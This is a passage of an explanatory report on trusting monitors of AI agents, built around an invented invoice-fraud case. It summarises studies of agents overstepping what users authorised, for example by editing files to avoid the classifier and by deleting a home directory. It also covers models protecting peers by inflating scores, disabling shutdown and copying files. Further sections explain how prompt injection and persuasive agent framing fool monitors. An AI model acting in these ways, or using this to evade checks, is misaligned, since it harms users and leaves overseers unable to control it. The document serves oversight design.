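2. The classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, without writing any reasoning. Its instructions are to err towards blocking. Most actions pass here, which keeps the check fast and cheap.
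3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier examines the same input again and reasons before it answers. Only the final instruction has changed, so it can reuse most of the processing from the first pass.
4. If the second answer is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

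The classifier first compares the action with more than 20 block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside. It then checks whether an exception applies, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A payment agent told to "pay Harlow" could make the same mistake if the vendor list contained both Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging.

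### What the classifier reads

In the March version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of its tool calls.

It removed the agent's prose so that a persuasive excuse could not sway the classifier, and tool results because they are the main route for prompt injections. The classifier seldom needs tool results. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can tell without reading the file that the user never asked for that.

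The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to its input. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier for the classifier to read and exposes it to less of the agent's framing. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it could no longer see their requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, so they support its choice of inputs but don't show how much difference that choice makes.

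The published error rates separate the fast filter from the full process:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. In the ordinary traffic, it cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40. It also released about 5 of the 52 overeager actions and 39 of the 1,000 data leaks after the filter had correctly flagged them. If the same rates applied to the company's 1,000 daily payments, adding the second stage would reduce mistaken holds from about 85 a day to 4, but more than twice as many bad payments would get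 through.

The 17% is the most useful of these figures because it is based on real agent mistakes, though it is uncertain because there were only 52 of them. Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Such careful reviewers may be rare, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

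### Mistaking something else for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that the approval covers everything the action would affect. Anthropic found no rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

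The same mistake could happen in accounts payable. Last week the finance manager approved a new bank account for a different supplier. A monitor might wrongly infer from this that the manager is happy for the agent to update bank details in general.

Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation requires an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to force-push, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the prohibition's conditions have been met. But the classifier finds prohibitions by rereading the conversation and may lose one when the software condenses a long session, so important prohibitions belong in a written rule.

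This kind of judgement is hard when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests about tasks such as cancelling old computing jobs, with other people's jobs listed next to the user's own. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions that the agent attempted, a miss rate of 81.0%. The researchers say this rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

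Of those 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. A list of actions exempt from checking therefore has to suit the work. Editing a project file is usually harmless in programming, but if the company kept its vendor records in a spreadsheet in the agent's working folder, the same exemption would let the agent change a vendor's bank account details without a check.

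The classifier did check the other 91 unsafe actions, and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, so making it stricter would not have been a simple fix. It allowed actions aimed at a single target more often than sweeping ones, though differences between the tasks explain part of that. This is a concern for payments, because redirecting one supplier's money looks much less drastic than deleting a hundred files.

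OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox. A separate agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. In tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This is higher than the 83% implied by Anthropic's miss rate, but the two companies used different cases, and Anthropic's were real.

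### Does "settle the overdue invoices" cover a new bank account?

In the Harlow case, the finance manager asked the agent to "settle the overdue invoices". That plainly means paying Harlow Paper's invoice to the account on file, but the agent chose to change the account along the way.

Under a narrow definition of consent like Anthropic's, different requests would lead to these decisions:

| What the manager wrote | Change Harlow's account to 9915 | Reason |
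|---|---|---|
| "Which invoices are overdue?" | Block | A question authorises no changes |
| "Settle the overdue invoices" | Block | The request covers payments, not vendor records |
| "Settle the overdue invoices. You can update vendor records." | Block | The request names no supplier or account |
| "Change Harlow Paper's account to 9915 and pay invoice 4620." | Allow | The request names the action and its details |

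The third row is judged strictly because general permission to update vendor records does not cover account 9915, which the manager may never have seen. The agent can ask, with only a short delay. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to notice.

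Now suppose the monitor also reads the agent's explanation: "Harlow's finance office has confirmed its new account. Settling the invoice requires current details, so this update is part of your request." Without the explanation, the monitor has only the manager's sentence and a call that replaces 2207 with 9915. These obviously don't match, so the monitor should block the change. The explanation makes the change look necessary and already checked, so the monitor might well allow it, although the only "confirmation" was the fraudster's email.

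The last row of the table shows the limit of judging authorisation. If the manager had read the same fraudulent email and believed it, the change would be fully authorised, but Harlow Paper would still lose its money. The company therefore also needs the rule that a clerk must verify new accounts, and no request should be able to override that rule. Anthropic's classifier settings similarly distinguish "soft" blocks, which a sufficiently specific request can override, from "hard" blocks, which nothing the user writes can override.

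### Facts the monitor needs from elsewhere

Removing tool results also makes ordinary payments harder to judge. The manager who writes "settle the overdue invoices" never mentions account 2207. The monitor sees a call to pay $8,200 to that account, but not the earlier tool result showing that the account is on file. It can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and accepts it in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

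Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much a monitor can miss when it judges only text. They wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Under auto mode, the damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's default, so the figure is better evidence of the effect of missing information than of the product's performance.

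Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, reports the effects to a language model, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper in the same coding agent cut the harm to 6.9%. In a separate comparison, a model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report of effects and 1.0% with one.

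Showing the model more of the conversation helped less than reporting the command's effects. Without a report of effects, showing it the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. With the report, the model did best when it saw only the command, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. The user's request still matters, though, because some actions can't be judged without it. Nobody in these tasks would have wanted the hidden damage, but whether the $8,200 payment to Harlow Paper is right depends on what the manager asked for.

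A company cannot try out a bank transfer and then undo it, and Caper has the same limit with anything that leaves its container. But the company can test a change on a copy of the vendor file and show the monitor the difference. For a payment, the accounts system could attach a short note, such as "account 2207 matches the vendor file; a clerk last verified it on 3 March".

In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. It also added explicit rules about where sensitive data may go. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught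 about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

This suggests that the extra information helps against attacks Anthropic had not seen. It does not show that the classifier got better at recognising consent. The 7% also cannot replace the earlier 17%, because the 7% came from attacks Apollo designed to find weaknesses, while the 17% came from agents' honest overreach.

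According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier currently reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and all tool calls except simple lookups. It still does not read tool results. Claude Code adds a check for unsaved work before a command that could destroy it, and customers can attach notes from their own software. For the payment agent, such a note should contain only facts that the accounts system has established itself, because quoting the supplier's email would again let prompt injections reach the classifier.

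### When one agent instructs another

Many companies divide work between agents, and when one agent passes a task to another, its instructions can look like the user's. Suppose the manager writes only "settle the overdue invoices", but a coordinating agent reads the fraudulent email and tells a second agent, "Change Harlow Paper's account to 9915 and pay invoice 4620." A monitor watching the second agent finds that instruction where the user's request would normally be. Because the instruction names the action and the account, the account change passes even a strict test of consent, although the manager never asked for it.

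The second agent is unlikely to object. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

*MasDrift* (2026), a study of authorisation in multi-agent systems, describes how the user's restrictions can also weaken or vanish each time one agent hands a task to another, even though the task's goal survives. If the manager had added "but don't touch vendor records", the coordinating agent might have passed on the request without that restriction. In a real case that the study cites, a second agent deleted most of a user's home directory. OpenAI traced the problem to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had never authorised.

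Anthropic runs its classifier at both ends of a handover between agents. Before the second agent starts, the classifier compares the proposed task with what the user wrote. In the Harlow case, it would compare the manager's sentence with the instruction to change the account, and could refuse the handover. The timing matters because once the second agent starts, the instruction is no longer recognisable as an agent's choice.

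The second agent may also go wrong later, for example after reading a prompt injection, so the classifier checks its actions as it works and reviews all of them when it finishes. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, but with a warning. The final review is too late to stop a payment, so the earlier check on that action has to catch it. In the current version, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

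These checks depend on the classifier interpreting every request correctly. Another approach is to pass a machine-readable record of what the user authorised along with the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the "transitive delegation problem", in which a tool may receive a call that has valid credentials but, after several handovers, no longer has any connection to what the user authorised. One remedy is a digital token that each agent can narrow before passing it on, for example by limiting the recipient, the number of uses or the time. Invoice 4620 is for $7,900, so its token could allow "one payment of up to $7,900 to account 2207, today". The second agent could not use that token to pay account 9915, even if it treated that payment as authorised.

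The receiving system must then check both who is making the current request and the authority that came with it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) explains that neither check can replace the other, because the sender is often not the person who granted the authority. If an agent turns "settle the overdue invoices" into a token, the company still needs a monitor to judge whether the token matches that instruction.

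### Training a judge on invented misconduct

Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier on, and most companies will have fewer. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) investigated whether invented examples could make up for a shortage of real ones. They looked for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. They wrote a definition of scheming, which they call a constitution, and had language models generate runs that did and did not fit it.

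The researchers generated runs with two methods and kept 1,000 from each. In the first, STRIDE, one model writes a complete run and revises it after another model has judged how realistic it looks. In the second, Gloom, one model plays an agent with a hidden goal while another plays the tools it uses. The researchers then tested three models as monitors, each with 15 different sets of instructions, and had them rate how suspicious every run was from 1 to 10. These monitors are "black-box" because they do not see the agent's reasoning. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, they see tool results, and they review finished runs, so they could not hold a payment.

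The best monitors were then tested on 7,500 new runs in which agents worked in realistic test environments. In half of them, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking account details while transferring money, and a program had confirmed that it succeeded. Each monitor's score was the average share of these harmful runs it caught as the false positive rate went from 0% to 20%. A perfect monitor would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.1. The monitor chosen using STRIDE scored 0.866, and the one chosen using Gloom scored 0.853.

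Invented misconduct can help a company choose a monitor before it has seen any real misconduct. But a 20% false positive rate would mean 200 false alarms on 1,000 honest invoices, and the average does not show how the monitors perform at the much lower rates that a payment system needs. The test also left out runs in which the agent attempted the harmful task and failed, so it provides little evidence of how well the monitors catch clumsy attempts.

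With one exception, refining the instructions further, by hand or by automatic optimisation, either made no significant difference or made the monitor worse on the new runs because it had adapted to quirks of the synthetic ones. A monitor chosen using 1,000 runs from the realistic environments did no better, scoring 0.81, so the synthetic data was probably not the main obstacle. Storf and colleagues recommend writing a varied set of instructions, testing them on synthetic runs and keeping the best.

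The monitors sometimes accepted a harmful action because the agent disclosed it and described it as harmless, or gave a plausible technical reason for it. They also mistook scheming for excessive helpfulness. Similarly, a monitor looking for scheming might accept a change to Harlow's bank details if the agent said it made the change "so that the invoice could go out on time".

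## Choosing a monitor that can be trusted

A monitor can do well in tests and still fail the company that relies on it, especially if it is a language model with some of the agent's own weaknesses. A trusted monitor, sometimes called a sentinel, is one that there is good reason to think is able, willing and free to report what it sees. It can fall short in four ways:

| Failure | In the Harlow case | Remedy |
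|---|---|---|
| It does not understand the action | It sees the change of account and the payment but does not connect them | A more capable monitor, or more facts about the action |
| What it reads deceives it | A line in the fraudster's email persuades it that a clerk verified the account | Keep text by the agent and by outsiders away from it |
| It is unwilling to report | It recognises the fraud but stays silent to protect the agent | A separate model or a fresh conversation, with no stake in the result |
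| Someone alters or bypasses it | The agent pays through a tool that the monitor does not check | Run it on a separate machine and send every payment through it |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Developers have measured whether more capable models judge better and whether monitors reduce the damage from prompt injections. Researchers have studied unwillingness only in staged scenarios. The case for isolation rests mostly on reasoning that computer security specialists worked out more than 50 years ago.

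### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who could write programs and use them to seize control of the operating system. Anderson's solution was a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that carries out this check must meet three requirements:

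- It must always be invoked, even when the operating system itself makes the attempt.
- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody could vouch for a check that others can alter.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson considered virtually impossible to validate.

The software around a language model monitor determines whether it is always invoked. The company could give the bank login only to a gateway that consults the monitor before every payment. Coding products have narrower coverage. Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox and, according to OpenAI's documentation, one approval setting leaves it with nothing to review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

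The company can prevent ordinary tampering by keeping the monitor's files and instructions on a machine the agent cannot reach. But if the monitor is a language model, the agent or a stranger can still change its verdict by writing text that it reads. In adversarial tests, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where their reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved.

Language models are too large to verify. They consist of billions of learned numbers, and there is no exact definition of "what the user authorised" to check them against.

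A short program can meet all three requirements, so it makes sense to have one control the payments and use the language model as a second check. The program holds the bank login and applies the rule about verified accounts, then sends the payment to the model for assessment. It releases the payment only if both checks pass, and holds it if the model does not respond. If the model were deceived, it could fail to stop a bad payment, but the program would still block any payment that the rule forbids.

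Anderson's insistence on checking the operating system applies to agents too, because they now help write the software that monitors them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that if AI systems contribute to the monitors and logs that later oversee AI, oversight becomes "part of the attack surface rather than an independent safeguard". A coding agent with access to the payment gateway could add an exemption weeks before anyone used it, so someone other than the agent has to approve changes to the gateway. The review also argues that human checks are unlikely to keep up, because people's capacity to review work probably won't grow with AI output and they tend to scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it.

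### How far monitors resist prompt injection

Besides the classifier, Claude Code has a scanner that looks for hidden instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even without these safeguards, so most of the protection came from the agents' own resistance. The monitor made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced successful attempts from about 137 to 42 out of 720, or from 19.03% to 5.83%.

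These attacks aimed to hijack the agent. An attacker who knew about the monitor might write a different message to persuade it that the action was legitimate. The test therefore shows that a monitor can limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it is weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could deceive the monitor.

### Handing control to something simpler

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem, because the best controller may be too complex to verify. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over when the capable one is about to do something unsafe.

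In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle using two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but provably correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any items. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

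There may be no equally simple way to check whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the aircraft would remain stable after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

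In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call those conditions the recoverable region. The simple controller guarantees recovery only from inside this region, so it must take over before the system leaves the region.

For the payment agent, the simple controller could be a program that freezes the invoice and sends it to a clerk. After the bank details changed at 10:31:55, the company could still recover by restoring the account ending 2207 from its log. Once the bank had accepted the payment at 10:32:04, freezing the invoice would not bring the money back. The switch to the simple controller therefore has to happen before the payment, even if the monitor has not yet identified what went wrong.

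Engineers can calculate a recoverable region from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Nobody has such a model of an accounts department, so the company has to judge from experience what it can undo. Freezing work can also cause harm. If the program froze 300 invoices, some suppliers might charge late fees or stop delivering. An agent stopped halfway through moving the vendor file to new software could leave the file unusable. A company that copies the Simplex design without a verified way to recover does not get the design's guarantee.

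### A weaker model or an equally strong one

A weak monitor can supervise a strong agent when the agent's actions are much easier to check than to carry out, just as checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. For example, it takes little skill to find out whether a clerk has confirmed the account ending 9915. But if the agent writes a new program to reconcile the accounts, judging that program may take as much skill as writing it.

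This creates a dilemma for anyone using a language model as a monitor. A weaker, well-understood model may miss what a stronger agent does. An equally strong model is more likely to understand, but it raises the same doubts as the agent, because it may have the same blind spots or hidden goals. The main options compare as follows:

| Monitor | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | People can verify it, and no argument can sway it | It cannot interpret a vague request, and false records can fool it |
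| Older or weaker model | People have had longer to study it, and it is less capable of carrying out a hidden plan | It may not understand the agent's work |
| Equally strong model | It can follow more complicated actions | It may share the agent's faults |
| Model from another developer | It is less likely to share faults that come from one company's training | Another company sees the data, and the models may still make the same mistakes |

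Stronger models appear to be more capable monitors. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 coding sessions that contained planted failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Each model rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. Newer and larger models were better on average at ranking the sessions and matching the reference scores. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intentions.

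A monitor can identify a violation and still rate it too low to raise an alarm. In one of Apollo's sessions, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process that changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, because the system was internal and the process had finished without errors. The newer Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rated it 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated it 7.

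Apollo's reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used language models, although those models were told which failure had been planted. The researchers agreed with the scores in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Still, because the process relied on language models, the results are better for comparing models with each other than for estimating how often each would be right.

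Products in 2026 often use an older or smaller model to monitor a newer or stronger one. When Anthropic described auto mode in March, its classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. By May, according to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode also covered sessions with the company's larger Opus models. In April, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. Both companies may have changed their monitors since, but a monitor can end up older than its agent whenever a company upgrades the agent first. Apollo advises against using Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge because cheaper or better options exist, though its advice concerns scoring finished sessions, which is a different task from blocking individual actions.

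A monitor that was once good enough can also become inadequate. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from UK AISI, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed research on human oversight of AI. They identified more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade, many of which follow from models becoming more capable or working more independently. Newer methods, such as examining a model's internal computations, are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

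These are forecasts based on expert judgement. In an accompanying post, Taylor describes present oversight as "pretty decent" and writes that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things. The report regards monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. It recommends that developers forecast whether the conditions they rely on will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". For example, a company that tested its monitor on last year's agent should not assume that the result still holds after an upgrade.

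Monitoring the payment agent requires a language model only to check whether the manager's request covers the payment. That check is simple enough that an older model may do it well, and the company can test one before paying for a stronger model.

### Whether models go easy on themselves or each other

A monitor based on the same model as the agent might be lenient towards the agent's actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate the same action in different settings. In one setting, the model saw the action in a fresh conversation, as something a user had submitted. In the others, the model rated the action in a conversation where it appeared to have just taken that action itself.

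When GPT-5 rated computer code in a fresh conversation, its scores separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated its own code in the same reply that produced it, and to 0.92 when it was asked in the next turn. In another test, a monitor's bias towards its own output made it five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it rated the leak as its own action.

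Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably remove the bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came mainly from judging the action in the same conversation that produced it, so the remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more computation, because the monitor cannot reuse the processing already done for the agent.

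Ordinary tests can miss an agent's leniency towards its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that had made GPT-5 lenient towards itself. A company that plans to have an agent check its own work therefore needs to test it on actions it has just taken, instead of a fixed set of examples.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the effect would be in long, realistic runs. The results also do not show that the monitors in Claude Code or Codex are lenient, since both products make the check in a separate model call.

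Models may also protect other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that could lead to another AI agent being shut down. In one task, a model had to score the other agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. Without being told to protect the other agent, some models inflated its score, switched off the shutdown setting or copied its files to safety. They did so more often when the records showed that the two agents had cooperated well, with rates of up to 99%.

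*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but not always of the same size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also tested four models with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which suggests that the cause is not loyalty among AIs. Smaller Qwen3.5 models generally showed more of this behaviour than larger ones, so a company should not assume that a weaker model will be more willing to monitor other AIs.

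Unlike the monitors in these experiments, a payment monitor usually has no record of friendly cooperation with the agent, and holding an $8,200 payment does not shut down any agent. The experiments did not test whether deployed monitors let harmful actions through to protect an agent. They suggest some easy precautions, such as not telling the monitor about its past relationship with the agent or what will happen to the agent after an alarm.

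*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding the models' names from their AI supervisor in a system that analyses political debate. This would be easy, but the other findings give reason to doubt that it would help much. In Khullar's tests, labels stating who wrote the code barely changed the ratings, and in the replication, the models protected humans as well.

### When two monitors miss the same thing

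Adding a second monitor helps only as far as it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier on real overeager actions, and the company holds a payment if either monitor objects. If each monitor has miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

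If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and the pair misses 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9%. If the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 0.0289 + 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.83, or about 9.9%. For 50 attempted frauds a year, the results would be:

| Monitoring | Miss rate | Frauds missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 17% | 8.5 |
| Two monitors, independent misses | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| Two monitors, correlation of 0.5 | 9.9% | 5.0 |
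| Two monitors, identical misses | 17% | 8.5 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor misses about 58% of the frauds that the first missed. It also adds false alarms.

Models from the same developer tend to make similar errors. Apollo Research measured how far each model's severity ratings were from the reference scores and found that these errors had correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. The best combinations of two or three models always came from different developers, and averaging their ratings worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

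The 0.78 cannot replace the 0.5 in the calculation because it describes rating errors across all sessions, not how often two monitors miss the same harmful action. Faults in the reference scores could also make the models' errors look more similar than they are. A company should run both monitors on the same harmful test cases and count how often both miss. The test needs to be fairly large. With 52 cases, the company would expect about 1.5 shared misses if the monitors were independent and about 5 if the correlation were 0.5, and chance could easily hide that difference.

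How the company combines the ratings also affects which actions raise an alarm. In Apollo's production example, Opus 4.8 gave a severity of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6 and GPT-5.5 gave 7. If the alarm threshold were 7, the average of 6 would not raise an alarm, but GPT-5.5's rating would if one model were enough.

Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping some sources of evidence out of training and choosing ones unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. Using models from different developers only partly achieves this, because both models may approve the payment if they read a vendor file in which the agent has already replaced 2207 with 9915. A language model that reads the manager's request and a short program that reads the clerk's phone records are less likely to fail together.

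### Proposed sentinels and demonstrated results

Several proposals describe an external sentinel that would monitor agents. *The Sentinel System* (2026) presents itself as the first operational design for external oversight that follows an AI system's behaviour over time. The design assigns a risk level to each proposed action, adds up the risk across a run, and then allows, modifies or blocks the action. In the paper's controlled experiments, the version that considered the whole sequence detected gradual escalation early, while checking each step separately missed it.

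This supports giving a monitor the agent's history, which would also help in the Harlow case. It does not show that the monitor can be trusted. A sentinel outside the agent may be harder to tamper with, but it can still misinterpret an action or rely on a false record. Letting it modify actions adds another risk, because a sentinel that can rewrite a payment has some of the agent's power and needs monitoring too.

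Each claim about a design calls for a different kind of result:

| Design claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The sentinel is independent | Agents that try to alter or bypass it fail |
| It understands whole runs | It catches more harmful runs than a step-by-step monitor with the same false positive rate |
| It resists deception | It misses no more when attackers write messages aimed at it |
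| It reports faithfully | It flags its own model's harmful actions as often as another model's |

Existing products have more evidence than this, including published error rates on real actions, but they do not meet the whole standard either. Trębacz and colleagues state that Codex's reviewer offers no security guarantees and is not a defence against scheming. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds important gaps in what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about monitoring their own agents after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flag, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

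UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also reports that experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether monitoring agents' actions will be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that block or undo suspicious actions. If even a good monitor is not enough, developers need stronger evidence before deployment that the agent itself is safe.

### What trust costs

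The company has to test the monitor on the kinds of fraud it faces, since published results mostly concern coding. It also has to isolate the monitor on a separate machine with a separate login, and have somebody maintain them. Using several models costs more. Apollo's recommended trio of strong models from three developers cost $0.89 per coding session, compared with $0.044 for a cheap pair. At those prices, checking 1,000 invoice runs would cost $890 or $44 a day, though a run of ten calls should cost less to check than a typical coding session.

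The company has to repeat the vetting whenever it upgrades the agent or the monitor. A new agent may do things the old monitor cannot interpret, and a new monitor may miss things the old one caught. Anthropic's improved classifier, for example, missed a few of Apollo's attacks that the previous version had caught.

The monitor also has access to every invoice, bank account and request from the finance manager, so anyone who broke into it could learn whom the company pays and which payments receive the least scrutiny. If the monitor runs on another developer's model, a second outside company may receive the same information. The company can limit this exposure by sending the monitor only what each decision requires. To judge a payment to Harlow Paper, the monitor needs the manager's request, the amount and confirmation that a clerk verified the account, but not the full vendor file or the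 power to make payments.

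## Testing the monitor and setting its alarm threshold

Before a monitor starts holding payments, the company needs to know how many frauds it would miss and how many honest payments it would delay. Both numbers depend on the alarm threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm. Take a monitor that rates every call from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and assume that 10 of the day's 10,000 calls are harmful. With invented rates for the first and last rows, the choice might look like this:

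| Alarm at a score of | False positive rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Harmful calls missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2% | 5% | 200 | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 1.7 |
| 9 or more | 0.05% | 45% | 5 | 4.5 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the company needs a better monitor or has to give the monitor better information. Monitors that answer yes or no have a threshold too, set by the wording of their instructions.

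The middle row shows the rates Anthropic measured for its coding-agent classifier. A payment monitor's rates could be quite different, so the calculations that follow only illustrate the method.

### Why most alarms are false

Of the 10,000 calls, 9,990 are harmless, and with a false positive rate of 0.4%, the monitor flags about 40 of them. With a miss rate of 17%, it catches 8.3 of the 10 harmful calls on an average day. Precision, the share of alarms that are for harmful calls, is therefore 8.3 ÷ 48.3, or about 17%.

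If only one call a day is harmful, the monitor still raises about 40 false alarms but only 0.83 true ones. Precision falls to about 2%, so a clerk investigates about 49 alarms for each harmful call found.

These results surprise people because a monitor that passes 99.6% of harmless calls sounds as if its alarms should nearly always be right. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which here is how common the harm is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the point to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. It concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

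The same holds for the payment agent. If *b* is the share of calls that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

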